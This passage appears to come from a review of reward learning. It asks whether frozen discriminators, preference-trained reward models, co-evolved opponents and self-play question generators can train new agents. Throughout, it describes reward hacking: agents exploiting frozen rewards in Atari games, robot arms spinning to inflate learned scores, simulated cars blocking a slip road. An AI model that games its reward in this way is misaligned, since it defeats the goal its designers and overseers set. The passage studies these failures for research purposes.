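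In *SMP*, Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a discriminator trained with one policy can be reused as a motion prior for others. They trained the two together, then froze the discriminator and used it to train new policies on the same task. They also built a replacement, the score-matching motion prior, which is trained without any learner.

The replacement is a diffusion model trained only on recorded motion. To score a character's movement, the program takes a clip of ten frames, adds random noise and has the model predict the noise. The model predicts well when the underlying movement resembles the recordings, so a small error earns a high reward. A new learner's first attempts look nothing like the recordings, so the model could easily score them wrongly. Heavy noise reduces this problem, because it makes odd movements and natural ones look more alike, and the model has trained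 on heavily noised clips. But it also hides fine detail, so the method averages the errors at three noise levels, after rescaling them so that no level dominates.

| Measure | AMP, discriminator still training | AMP, discriminator frozen | SMP, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style accuracy, average of 12 styles | 0.962 | 0.205 | 0.962 |
| Task return in the same runs | 0.874 | 0.771 | 0.879 |
| Task return when steering, one running dataset | 0.634 | 0.243 | 0.914 |
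| Error when copying single clips, in metres | 0.046 | 0.246 | 0.046 |

The frozen discriminators failed even though the task and the training method were unchanged. In the "AeroPlane" style, where the character should run with its arms spread, the new policies scored 0.871 on the task and 0.000 on style. The discriminator's accuracy fell as the new policies trained, which indicates that they were reward hacking by learning movements it wrongly scored as natural. However, copying a walk became only a little less accurate, and some runs in the "Zombie" style seem to have worked.

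SMP took longer than AMP to train one policy (11.5 hours against 6.2), partly because its diffusion model covers 100 styles and is much larger than a discriminator for one style. It also did worse at skipping, with a style accuracy of 0.646 against AMP's 0.985. Still, SMP's results are good evidence that a frozen reward can match one that keeps training, if the frozen reward's formula refers only to the recorded motion.

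Later work has kept the frozen model but added to it or used it differently. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) adds a small trainable adapter that uses the most relevant recorded motions to adjust SMP's model to the situation. The adapter needs the reference recordings again, which gives up part of SMP's convenience. *FMP* (2026) uses a frozen model to turn a noised clip back into a natural movement, then rewards the character for staying close to the result.

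### Discriminators that share the policy's goal

A frozen discriminator can also be better than one that is still learning. In *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a system to read a handwritten digit in a cluttered image through a small moving window. The policy moves the window, and the discriminator identifies the digit from what the window has shown. In the standard version, the policy's reward rises with the probability the discriminator assigns to the correct digit.

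Both networks normally start from scratch, which makes for a slow beginning. A discriminator that cannot yet read digits gives an almost meaningless reward, and a policy that looks at the background gives the discriminator nothing to learn from. Li and colleagues took a discriminator from a finished run, froze it and trained a new policy on it. The new policy learned faster and became more accurate than one whose discriminator was learning at the same time. (They call this swap "reward hacking", which has nothing to do with the usual meaning.)

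GAIL rewards the policy for fooling the discriminator, so perfect training leaves a discriminator that cannot distinguish the policy's behavior from the expert's. The digit-reading policy is instead rewarded when the discriminator is right, so training leaves the discriminator at its most informative. The correct answer also comes from outside the two networks. Because the policy doesn't know the digit when it moves the window, the probability that the pixels it has revealed belong to a 7 is the same whichever policy revealed them. The discriminator's correct output is therefore not defined in terms of a particular policy. The policy also has less room to exploit the discriminator, since it can only choose where to look, while a simulated humanoid can get into postures that no discriminator has seen.

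The evidence for the swap comes from one fairly simple task with three random seeds, and a shared goal doesn't always give a discriminator such a fixed target. Li and colleagues also study skill discovery, in which a policy receives a random label and is trained to behave so that the discriminator can identify it. The labels acquire their meanings only during training. If label 7 came to mean the top right room in one run, that run's discriminator would give low scores to a second policy that had learned equally distinct skills under different labels. A new policy trained from scratch with that discriminator could probably still learn the old labels.

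*DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) applies a similar principle to robot manipulation. Its discriminator separates successful attempts from failed ones, whereas GAIL's separates the expert's attempts from the learner's, so the policy in *DrS* is trained to succeed rather than to fool the discriminator. A simple check in the simulator determines which attempts succeeded. The method also stores old attempts so that the discriminator still has failures to learn from after the policy has become good.

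Long tasks get one discriminator per stage. Opening a cabinet door, for example, involves reaching the handle, pulling the door open and then letting go while the door stays still. For a robot that has arrived in state $s'$ during stage $k$, the reward is

$$R(s') = k + \tfrac{1}{3}\tanh\bigl(\text{Discriminator}_k(s')\bigr)$$

The tanh function keeps its output between −1 and 1, so rewards in stage 1 lie between 0.67 and 1.33 and those in stage 2 between 1.67 and 2.33. Moving to a later stage therefore always raises the reward, and the discriminator guides the robot within each stage. For the cabinet, engineers had to write two yes-or-no checks, whereas a hand-made reward took more than 100 lines of code.

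Mu, Liu and Su tested the frozen rewards on new objects in three families of tasks (picking and placing, opening cabinet doors and turning taps) with more than 1,000 variants. New agents learned faster and performed better than agents trained only on the success signal, and on some tasks they did about as well as with hand-made rewards. However, the rewards still partly reflect the original learner, because how often a state leads to success depends partly on whose attempts were stored. If those attempts came from a clumsy robot, a difficult grip will get a low score even if a better robot could have used it.

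## Training a new agent on a reward learned from preferences

A reward learned from preferences looks easier to reuse than an imitation discriminator. A person comparing two clips judges which behaviour is better, and that judgement should not depend on which agent produced the clips. The reward's definition therefore does not involve the learner, although the learner does supply the clips. When a frozen reward does not work for a new agent, the likely causes are therefore gaps in the data or a weak learning signal.

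### Collecting comparisons during training

Christiano and colleagues first asked for comparisons between clips from an untrained agent, then asked less often as it trained. When the agent had trained for twice as long, they asked for about half as many comparisons per step. The reward needs enough early comparisons to get the agent started and enough later ones to keep up with its new behaviour. With 700 human comparisons per task, their agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks.

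Agents did poorly when all the comparisons were collected at the start of training. In the video game Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The network had learned only part of the true reward from clips of a beginner, and without new comparisons, it misled the agent as the agent gained experience. A retraining test reverses this mismatch by training a new agent on a reward learned from a more experienced agent's clips.

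### Frozen rewards in Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games. In their main set-up, the agent first imitated recordings of a human player, then trained for 50 million steps on a reward learned from up to 6,800 comparisons between pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs, a program made the comparisons instead of a person, choosing the clip that earned more points. The researchers also blacked out the on-screen score so the networks could not read it.

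The retraining test trained new agents on the frozen reward model from the best run on each game, a choice that if anything favoured the frozen rewards. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still learning, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, the learned score rose dramatically during training while the game score collapsed, which is a clear case of reward hacking. The paper reports no such collapse in the other six games.

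In most games, the frozen reward tracked the game score reasonably well over 1,000 steps, but less closely over 25 steps, the length of a clip. Ibarz and colleagues think this imprecise timing made some of the rewards hackable.

Suppose a character takes ten steps to reach a key and earns 1 point for picking it up. The training penalty depends only on each clip's total reward, so for any clip that contains the whole approach, a network that gives 0.1 for each step fits as well as one that gives 1 at the end. The original agent always picks up the key, so the difference doesn't affect it. A new agent might learn to walk back and forth just short of the key, collecting 0.1 for every step forward without ever scoring a point.

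Clips that end before the character reaches the key would help correct the timing, but useful comparisons are scarce in games like Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Points are so rare in these games that many pairs of clips contain none, and the program has to rate those clips as equal.

Ibarz and colleagues also sometimes saw the learned score rise while the game score fell when the reward was still being trained, but this was temporary. Reward hacking persisted only with frozen rewards. They conclude that a person who keeps giving feedback can prevent persistent reward hacking, at least in these games. A frozen reward is therefore more useful as a starting point for further comparisons than as a finished objective. Developers of language models face a similar choice, which a later section covers.

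### Better original agents, worse rewards

The Atari experiment did not examine why retraining fails. McKinney and colleagues investigated one possible factor, how much the original agent practices between rounds of comparisons. They used HalfCheetah, where the true reward is forward speed minus a penalty for large motor commands, and had a program generate preferences from that reward.

Every run used 2,000 comparisons, spread evenly over 50 rounds. Only the original agent's total training varied, from 1 million to 8 million steps, or 20,000 to 160,000 steps between rounds. For each amount of training, the researchers learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each, for a total of 50 retrainings. The new agents used the same algorithm and settings as the originals.

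More practice raised the original agents' scores but lowered the new agents' scores. Judging the rewards by the original agents' performance, as most earlier work had done, would have meant choosing the ones that were worst for training new agents.

To find out why, McKinney and colleagues looked at example sets of comparisons from the two ends of the range. In the set from an 8-million-step run, most clips showed behaviour with a high true reward. The clips from a 1-million-step run were spread much more evenly between poor and good behaviour.

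Rough arithmetic shows how this could happen. The 50 rounds have 40 comparisons each. Suppose the original agent needs 800,000 steps to learn to run well. With a budget of 1 million steps, it spends 40 rounds learning, so 1,600 comparisons show its progress from bad to good. With a budget of 8 million, it runs well after five rounds, so only 200 comparisons show that progress. The other 1,800 mostly compare one good run with another.

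McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that the second kind of data makes the network overfit to good running, so that it gives little guidance to an agent that cannot run yet. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. A stronger test would keep the amount of practice fixed and change only the mix of clips. They also plot true returns, and we cannot tell from these whether the new agents were hacking the reward or getting too little guidance from it.

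The effect did not appear in a simpler setting, a 10-by-10 grid where an agent earns a reward for reaching one corner. New agents did slightly better than the originals, and giving the originals more practice did not noticeably hurt them. After about 400,000 steps, however, the learned rewards moved further from the true reward according to EPIC, a measure of the distance between reward functions that ignores differences in scale and shaping. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small world the original agent either finds the best policy or fails to explore at all, which leaves little room for a gradual decline. The evidence for the effect of practice therefore comes from one simulated robot with a simple true reward.

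Some methods that help the original agent may make its reward less reusable. For example, *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that comparing behaviours that the current policy rarely produces is wasteful, and that it is better to learn a reward that is accurate for behaviour close to that policy's. It acknowledges that the comparisons it would avoid may improve the reward's overall quality. A new agent may need the comparisons that this approach leaves out.

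Other retraining tests have gone better. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) froze rewards from PEBBLE, a widely used method of learning from preferences, and trained new agents on them. On a simulated four-legged robot, the new agents did worse than, matched or beat the originals, depending on how many preference comparisons the reward was learned from. The paper's own method, REED, also trains the reward network to predict how the robot's state will change after each action. With 200 comparisons, new agents trained on REED's frozen rewards matched the originals, and with more than 200 they did better. They also learned faster than agents trained on the true reward. But on a two-legged walker, new agents usually did slightly worse than the originals with either method.

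Early exploration may explain part of the difference from HalfCheetah. PEBBLE's agents explore before they start learning the task, which gives the reward network more varied behaviour to learn from, and McKinney and colleagues left this stage out. REED's prediction task also uses unlabelled experience. But the robots and other details differ too, so the cause remains uncertain.

### Averaging several reward networks

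Gaps in the data do the most harm when the network gives high scores to the situations the data doesn't cover. To study this, McKinney and colleagues built a small world called "stay inside", a 20-by-20 grid divided into an inside half and an outside half by a wall with a doorway two cells wide. The true reward favours staying inside, and the original agents usually did, so few comparisons covered the outside.

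This retraining test was demanding because the new agents could exploit a falsely high score anywhere in the grid. A program calculated a nearly optimal policy for them directly from the frozen reward, so they did not have to learn by trial and error.

With a single reward network, some of the new agents trained over 20 seeds did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, scoring close to zero. When McKinney and colleagues used the average of five networks as the reward, every new agent did at least as well as its original. This benefit appeared only in retraining, since the original agents performed about the same with one network or five.

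Each of the five networks trains on a different random sample of the comparisons. Their scores tend to be similar for familiar cells and to differ for unfamiliar ones. Suppose the best cell inside is worth 10, and the networks give an unvisited cell outside scores of 14, −3, 2, −4 and 1. An agent trained on the first network alone would head for the outside cell, but an agent trained on the average of all five, which is 2, would stay inside.

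Averaging helps only if the networks make different mistakes. If the comparisons lead all five to the same wrong conclusion, the average will be wrong too. It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond a grid of 400 cells. The HalfCheetah experiments and those of Ibarz and colleagues each used a single network, so they don't show whether an ensemble would have prevented the new agents from failing. McKinney and colleagues caution that design choices that help in small experiments may not help at larger scale.

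### Accurate rewards that train bad agents

A coincidence in the data can easily mislead every network in an ensemble. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied such coincidences in three simulated robot tasks. They added varying amounts of random noise to an expert policy's actions and had a program compare the resulting attempts. Each reward network learned from 52,326 comparisons before any agent trained on it.

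| Task | Reward's accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success rate of agents trained on it | Success rate with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The agents trained on the learned reward were good at maximising it. On the reaching task, they scored 45.0 on average by that reward, compared with only 3.4 for agents trained on the true reward. They did this by folding the robot's arm and spinning it very fast. In the training data, faster movement was slightly correlated with higher reward, and none of the attempts involved spinning nearly that fast.

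In the feeding data, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the patient's face. Moving it further in that direction therefore looked like progress, and little in the data could teach the network that progress stops at the mouth. Agents trained on this reward brought the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it.

These failures show that a reward can be unusable for a new agent even if it never adapted to an old one. The HalfCheetah and feeding rewards were both learned from data that covered a limited range of behaviour. High accuracy on unseen comparisons does little to prevent such failures, because those comparisons usually cover the same range. In one test, a reward model with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5%. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising agents for straying from the training data, but the agents found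 ways to avoid the penalty and did even worse.

A reward can also depend on a coincidence and still train agents well. The networks in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* learned by predicting the true reward from an expert's behaviour, which should be easier than learning from preferences. Even so, one of them, described earlier, responded to a goal block disappearing. The researchers discovered this by measuring which pixels affected the output and then editing images by hand. The network gave a reward of about 1 when there was no goal block and about 0 when there were two, even when the agent was standing on one of them.

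In a world with two goals, the network gave entirely the wrong reward for success, but new agents trained on it did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. Standing on one goal earned about 0, and being anywhere else earned slightly less, so the agents still had a reason to reach a goal.

The same paper found that a reward network for the game Seaquest relied mainly on the score display. A network for Breakout relied on the ball instead, apparently because that game's display updates one step too late to be useful. When the researchers removed the display from Seaquest, the network's rewards became much noisier, but agents trained on them still earned 540 on average, compared with 934 for agents trained on the true reward. With the display present, the figures were 712 and 1,746, so the learned reward was fairly poor for training agents even when the network could use the display.

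Inspecting a reward network can thus reveal what it relies on, but in these experiments inspection did not predict how well a new agent would do. The Seaquest result also suggests that retraining tests can mislead, because a reward that relies on the score may successfully train new agents in the same game while having learned very little about how to play it.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

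Learning a reward entirely from comparisons leaves many opportunities for such mistakes. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start with a human-written reward and learn only a correction to it, a method they call Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR).

One of the tasks used to test PBRR is to control a group of self-driving cars so that motorway traffic flows well. The hand-written reward is the average speed. The cars learn to raise it by blocking a slip road, which keeps other vehicles from joining and slowing everyone down. In each round of PBRR, a policy trains on the current reward, and a program compares its attempts with those of a reference policy, which in this task imitates human drivers. A network then learns a correction to the hand-written reward.

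The training penalty discourages changes to the scores of attempts that the written reward already ranks correctly. When the written reward scores the worse of two attempts higher, the correction could raise the better one's score or lower the worse one's. PBRR favours lowering the worse one's, since hand-written rewards often go wrong by giving too much credit to some unwanted behaviour. Both restrictions fade over successive rounds in case the written reward has other faults.

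Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on the finished rewards with different random seeds, citing the failures that McKinney and colleagues had found. The new policies performed near-optimally in all three reported environments: the traffic task, a simulation of pandemic restrictions and one of insulin treatment for diabetes. Each result is an average over three seeds.

The new policies then trained for much longer than the policies used during repair. Performance did not drop in the traffic task, and it improved in the pandemic task. In the insulin task it eventually got worse, even though the reward, the environment and the training algorithm had not changed. The extra training had probably led the policies to behaviour that the comparisons did not cover. In HalfCheetah, by contrast, the original agent's extra practice caused the damage.

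These results are encouraging, but the retraining test included only repaired rewards, so it does not show that repairing a reward makes it more reusable than learning one from scratch. The written part probably helps, since it is the same for every learner and only the correction depends on the data.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as the policies used during repair. This is sensible advice for replacing an agent with a similar one, but it is less helpful for reusing the reward to train a stronger agent. A stronger agent may find flaws in the reward within that number of steps that a weaker one would find only after many more.

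## Fitness measured against co-evolving opponents

Engineers can make the test harder as the learner improves, instead of keeping the reward fixed. Competitive co-evolution does this with two populations, such as candidate solutions and problems for them to solve. A program scores each member by its results against the other population, discards the low scorers and replaces them with altered copies of the rest. A candidate's fitness depends on its current opponents, so the same candidate can score well in one generation and badly fifty generations later.

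### Sorting networks and their parasites

Hillis (1990) used the idea to look for short sorting networks in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*. A sorting network puts a list in order through a fixed sequence of steps, each of which compares the items in two given positions and swaps them if necessary. The shortest known network for lists of 16 items had 60 steps.

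The true goal here is easy to check because a network that sorts every list of 0s and 1s will sort any list. A 16-item network can therefore be fully tested on 2¹⁶ = 65,536 lists. Hillis first evolved a population of 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations, scoring them on samples of test lists. The best network had 65 steps, no better than a method from 1962.

Evolution kept getting stuck on decent networks that small changes only made worse. The tests also stopped being useful, because after a few generations almost every network passed most of them. Hillis noticed that the value of a test depended on which networks had evolved, and could differ between parts of the same population.

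Hillis therefore added a second population, the parasites. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test lists and scored a point for every list that its paired network failed to sort. If many networks shared a weakness, parasites that exposed it multiplied, and those networks lost their advantage. The best network now had 61 steps. He had given evolution a head start, both with and without parasites, by seeding the networks with 32 steps common to most of the best known designs.

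Suppose someone saved the final parasites and evolved new networks against them. A new network could pass the 10 or 20 lists it was tested on and fail thousands of others, because the saved lists were selected for exposing faults in different networks. The full set of 65,536 lists would still be a fair test for any network, but most problems have no equivalent test.

### Three failures in games with numbers

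When co-evolution goes wrong on a complicated problem, it is hard to tell why. Watson and Pollack's *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (2001) introduced games in which each candidate is a number or a short list of numbers, and higher is always better. Researchers can therefore check whether a candidate's results against its opponents match its true quality. Noble's lecture *Co-evolutionary Design II* describes the set-up and results.

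In the simplest game, each candidate is a number from 0 to 100 and the higher number wins. When each candidate in two populations of 25 faced 15 opponents, both populations climbed to the maximum. When each faced only one opponent, the populations periodically disengaged, meaning one side won so consistently that the scores no longer separated good candidates from bad ones.

Suppose two populations of numbers compete, the higher number wins each contest, and one population ranges from 60 to 70 while the other ranges from 40 to 50. Every member of the first population wins all its contests and every member of the second loses all of them, so selection within each population is random. Cartlidge and Bullock (2003), in *Caring versus Sharing*, point out that good populations are then likely to get worse. They studied a game in which a candidate is a string of 0s and 1s and its quality is the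 number of 1s. If a string of 100 digits has 90 ones, changing a random digit makes it worse nine times out of ten, so quality declines unless selection removes the harmful changes.

In a second game, each candidate has ten numbers, and the candidate with the higher number in the position where the two differ most wins. An all-rounder with 6 in every position loses to a specialist with 10 in the first position and 3 in the other nine, even though their totals are 60 and 37. They differ by 4 in the first position and by 3 elsewhere, so only the first position counts. The populations specialised in a few numbers at a time, and no true all-rounders evolved.

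The remaining game decides each contest on the number where the candidates are most alike. This small change is enough to produce cycles. The example below comes from Funes and Pujals, in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, with 4 added to every number to avoid negative values:

| Contest | Difference in first number | Difference in second number | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
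| (4, 4) against (3, 6) | 1 | 2 | (4, 4), on the first number |
| (3, 6) against (6, 5) | 3 | 1 | (3, 6), on the second number |
| (6, 5) against (4, 4) | 2 | 1 | (6, 5), on the second number |

Suppose (3, 6) replaces (6, 5), and (4, 4) then replaces (3, 6). Each newcomer has beaten its predecessor, yet the total has fallen from 11 to 9 to 8. Then (6, 5) can return and restart the cycle. In Watson and Pollack's runs, this kind of game sometimes lowered true quality, and Noble stresses that random drift was not the cause.

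Cycles do not always prevent progress. Funes and Pujals analysed a simple algorithm that keeps one candidate and replaces it whenever a random variation beats it. On an unlimited grid, the game in the table contains endless cycles, but the winning variations are better on average, so the candidate improves at a steady average rate. It drifts with no overall direction only if the possible winning steps cancel out exactly, and a larger population does not help in that case. In some other games, the average winning step leads to candidates that lose to their own ancestors. If the range of the numbers is limited, the algorithm can approach the best possible candidate without ever reaching it.

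### Replaying ancestors

When a population's opponents are also evolving, you can't tell from a graph of its fitness over time whether it is improving. A population that wins half its contests in generation 10 and half in generation 500 may have improved greatly alongside its opponents, or it may have cycled through the same strategies. Biologists call the first possibility the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who runs constantly to stay in the same place.

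In *Tracking the Red Queen*, Cliff and Miller (1995) dealt with this by saving the best individual from every generation and playing it against the best opponents from earlier generations. The results fill a grid, with one population's generations down the side and the other's along the top. Steady progress appears as a smooth change across the grid, since later individuals beat more of the old opponents, while cycling produces stripes. In the cycle above, a replay would show that (4, 4) beats its immediate predecessor but loses to the candidate before that. Olsson and colleagues applied much the same idea to image models by running tournaments between saved GAN discriminators and generators.

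Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish progress against current, past and new opponents, and only progress against new opponents shows that a strategy works in general. They report that competitive experiments had not shown long-term progress of that kind. Most often, populations kept abandoning and rediscovering similar strategies.

Replaying only the best individual from each generation can also miss changes in the rest of the population. If all the candidates lose every contest, for instance, the choice of "best" is arbitrary. Bader-Natal and Pollack, in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, therefore replay whole populations and compare the newest with the oldest one in memory. By their formulas, a run of 100 generations with 25 individuals on each side needs 15,000 contests to analyse the best individuals and 6.25 million to analyse all of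 them. Saving only every tenth generation cuts the larger figure to 62,500, at the risk of missing a short cycle.

Cliff and Miller used ancestors to measure progress after the fact, but Rosin and Belew (1997) made them part of the fitness score. Their "hall of fame" saves good individuals from earlier generations, and new candidates have to face some of them as well as the current opponents. A candidate can then no longer succeed just by using strategies that the current opponents have lost the ability to counter. Old fakes are kept when training a discriminator for the same reason. Rosin and Belew tested the method on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe.

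Competitive fitness sharing makes an opponent worth more if few candidates can beat it. If 20 candidates beat opponent A and only one beats opponent B, a win over A is worth 1/20 of a point and a win over B is worth a full point. The one candidate with the unusual skill to beat B therefore survives, even if it loses most of its other contests. This protects variety, but it makes a candidate's score depend on the other candidates in the population as well as on its opponents.

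A frozen hall of fame should be a better test for training a new learner than the last generation of opponents alone, because it covers beginners' mistakes as well as experts'. The HalfCheetah data of McKinney and colleagues apparently did not cover both well enough. But the hall contains only opponents from one run. A candidate that defeats all of them may lose to an opponent from another run, and because the hall is frozen, a learner can specialise in beating its members.

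A hall of fame also does little to help a candidate that loses to everybody. Cartlidge and Bullock instead change how parasites are scored, so that a parasite that defeats every host gets a lower fitness than one that defeats only some of them. They call this reducing virulence. Noble compares it to teaching, where an exam question that nobody can answer doesn't distinguish students who understand from those who don't.

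### Obstacle courses that only some histories can solve

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) evolved obstacle courses together with agents that each control a simulated two-legged walker. The walker has to cross gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground. The score rewards forward progress and penalises falls.

POET begins with one agent on an easy, flat course. It trains each agent on its own course and creates new courses by altering existing ones. It admits a new course only if the agent inherited from the parent course scores between 50 and 300 points on it, which excludes courses that are too hard or too easy. It also periodically tests every agent on the other courses and replaces a course's agent if one from another course does better.

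After POET had solved some difficult courses, Wang and colleagues trained new agents on them from scratch, using the same algorithm POET uses. The new agents failed, and some learned to stop in front of an obstacle because they lost points for falling but not for standing still. The researchers also tried starting agents on an easy course and changing it step by step into the target. This worked better than starting on the target itself but fell well short on POET's hardest courses.

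The score on a finished course does not seem to be a bad objective, because it uses the same formula for every walker and POET's own agents had earned high scores by getting across. But a beginner gained more from stopping than from its first clumsy attempts to jump. This is dependence by learning signal, and it shows that a good objective can fail a retraining test. The choice of courses, by contrast, depends on the learner by definition, because POET selects them to suit the agents it has at the time.

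Swapping agents between courses helps explain why gradually increasing the difficulty was not enough. In one case, an agent on flat ground had settled into a gait with one knee close to the ground. A copy moved to a course with stumps, where it had to learn to stand up straighter. Its descendant then returned to the flat course and walked better than the original. A plan that only made the flat course harder would not have included this return.

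The comparison doesn't show that only POET's history could have produced these agents, because it used one training algorithm, and another that explores more might solve the same courses from scratch. The test also favours POET because Wang and colleagues chose courses that POET had already solved, which excluded any that another method could solve and POET could not. Still, it makes sense for anyone who wants to reuse such a course to save the intermediate courses and agents too.

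### Language models that set their own questions

Since 2025, researchers have trained language models in a similar way. A proposer writes questions, a solver answers them, and the proposer's reward depends on how well the solver does. Like POET's admission rule, the reward favours tasks near the edge of the solver's ability.

In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) start with two copies of the same model and train them in turn. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer serves as the correct one, since no human has supplied an answer. If $\hat p$ is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, the main part of the proposer's reward is

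$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

A question earns 1 if five of the solver's ten answers agree, 0.4 if eight agree, and 0 if all ten agree. The same question can therefore earn 1 with the current solver and 0 with a better one.

The solver learns by comparing its attempts at the same question, and questions it gets right half the time give it the most reward variance to learn from. If it gets a question right with probability $p$, the variance of a right-or-wrong reward is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 1/2$ and zero at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$.

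*Absolute Zero* (2025) uses a single model as both proposer and solver, and its tasks are about short computer programs. The model might have to predict a program's output, work out which input produced a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. As *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains, the system checks each proposed task and obtains a correct answer before the model tries to solve it. If $\bar s$ is the solver's average success rate, the proposer earns

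$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - \bar s & \text{if } 0 < \bar s < 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In *Absolute Zero*, a task that the solver completes in one of eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875, and one that it completes in seven gets 0.125. This favours the hardest tasks that the solver can occasionally complete, while *R-Zero* favours tasks that it completes about half the time. Both give little or no reward for tasks that the solver can't complete, which serves the same purpose as reducing a parasite's virulence.

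Both methods improved their solvers on outside tests. *R-Zero* raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, by 6.49 points on mathematics and 7.54 on general reasoning. *Absolute Zero* raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model by 5.0 points on coding and 15.2 on mathematics, which it had not trained on directly. When *Absolute Zero* only prompted the proposer to write tasks, without training it, the overall average fell by just 1.4 points, so most of the gain came without the reward tuned to the solver.

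*R-Zero* also includes something close to ancestor replay. A solver saved after the first round did worse on the third round's questions than on the first's, so the questions had become harder by a fixed standard. Over the same rounds, the share of the solver's majority answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%. The proposer's reward could not reflect this decline because it measures agreement between answers, not their correctness.

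*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on *R-Zero* to train models that use tools to answer questions about images, makes a related criticism. Disagreement among the solver's answers shows that the solver is uncertain, but not whether using a tool would help or whether the question would teach it to use tools better. A question with two reasonable readings could split the answers evenly and earn the full reward without teaching the solver anything.

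Each solver trained on questions aimed at its own abilities, so these results do not establish whether the questions would help a different solver. A direct test would train an unrelated model on a fixed set of questions generated for one solver, then compare it with a copy of the same model trained on questions aimed at its own abilities.

The two methods would probably perform differently in such a test. A program's output is the same whichever model is trying to predict it, so the answers in *Absolute Zero* should remain correct for a new solver. A new model trained on the third-round questions from *R-Zero* would be trained on wrong answers to more than a third of them. The old proposer's rewards would not show which questions suit the new model in either case, but its trainers could find out with fairly little compute by having it attempt each saved question several times and keeping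 the ones it sometimes gets right.

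## Rewards tuned to the limits of one agent

In most of the cases so far, an objective came to depend on its learner as a side effect of training, but designers can also fit a reward to one agent on purpose. An agent with poor foresight or little time to learn may achieve more if its reward differs from its designer's real goal, just as a golfer whose shots always curve to the right may do better by aiming left of the flag. That aim would be wrong for a golfer who hits the ball straight, and a reward that makes up for one agent's weakness can be wrong for a better agent.

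### The optimal reward problem

A reward usually does two jobs. The designer uses it to judge the results, and the agent uses it to decide what to do. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two and look for the reward that makes a given agent do best by the designer's standard:

$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r \in R_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,E\rangle}\bigl[U(h)\bigr]$$

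Here $E$ is an environment drawn from a distribution $P$, and $A(r)$ is agent $A$ when it learns or plans with reward $r$. The history $h$ is everything that happens during the agent's lifetime in that environment, and $U(h)$ is its value to the designer. (Singh and colleagues call $U$ "fitness", because they wanted to know how evolution might have given animals drives such as curiosity.)

The formula depends on the agent by definition. It includes $\langle A(r), E\rangle$, since $U$ scores only the history that this particular agent produces, and $R_A$, the set of rewards the agent can use.

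If the set $R_A$ includes the true reward, the best reward in the set is at least as good for agent $A$ as the true one. This need not hold for any other agent. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, conjecture that the advantage disappears for an agent without limits, which can maximise the true reward directly.

### A reward that works only for a short-sighted agent

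An agent is in a row of seven squares that contains a snack and a meal. At each step it moves one square left or right and earns the reward for the square it enters. The episode ends when it eats the snack or the meal.

| | Snack | Start | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Altered reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

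The agent compares all plans up to a certain length, takes the first step of the best one and then plans again. If two plans are worth the same, it chooses the one that lets it eat sooner.

Suppose the agent looks two steps ahead. With the true reward it eats the snack, because the meal is five steps away and everything else within reach is worth 0. With the altered reward, two steps to the right earn 1 + 2 = 3, which beats the snack, so it heads towards the meal. When it reaches square 4, it eats the meal, because eating earns 10 while stepping back and returning earns 3 + 4 = 7.

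An agent that looks three steps ahead also reaches square 4, but there it finds a better plan, which is to step back, return and then eat, for 3 + 4 + 10 = 17. After stepping back to square 3 and returning to square 4, it faces the same choice again, so it never eats. An agent with unlimited foresight doesn't eat either, because going back and forth earns 7 every two steps indefinitely.

| How far the agent looks ahead | True score when given the true reward | True score when given the altered reward |
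|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 1 | 10 |
| Three steps | 1 | 0 |
| No limit | 10 | 0 |

So looking one step further ahead drops the agent's score from perfect to zero. This happens because the altered reward was right for an agent with less foresight, not because of missing data or a network error.

### Experiments with foraging agents

In one of the experiments by Singh and colleagues, a simulated bird looks for worms in a 3-by-3 grid made up of three dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of a corridor. When the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird can see a worm only when they are on the same square. Its planning program treats the current observation as if it contained everything relevant, so the bird doesn't keep track of which corridors it has checked.

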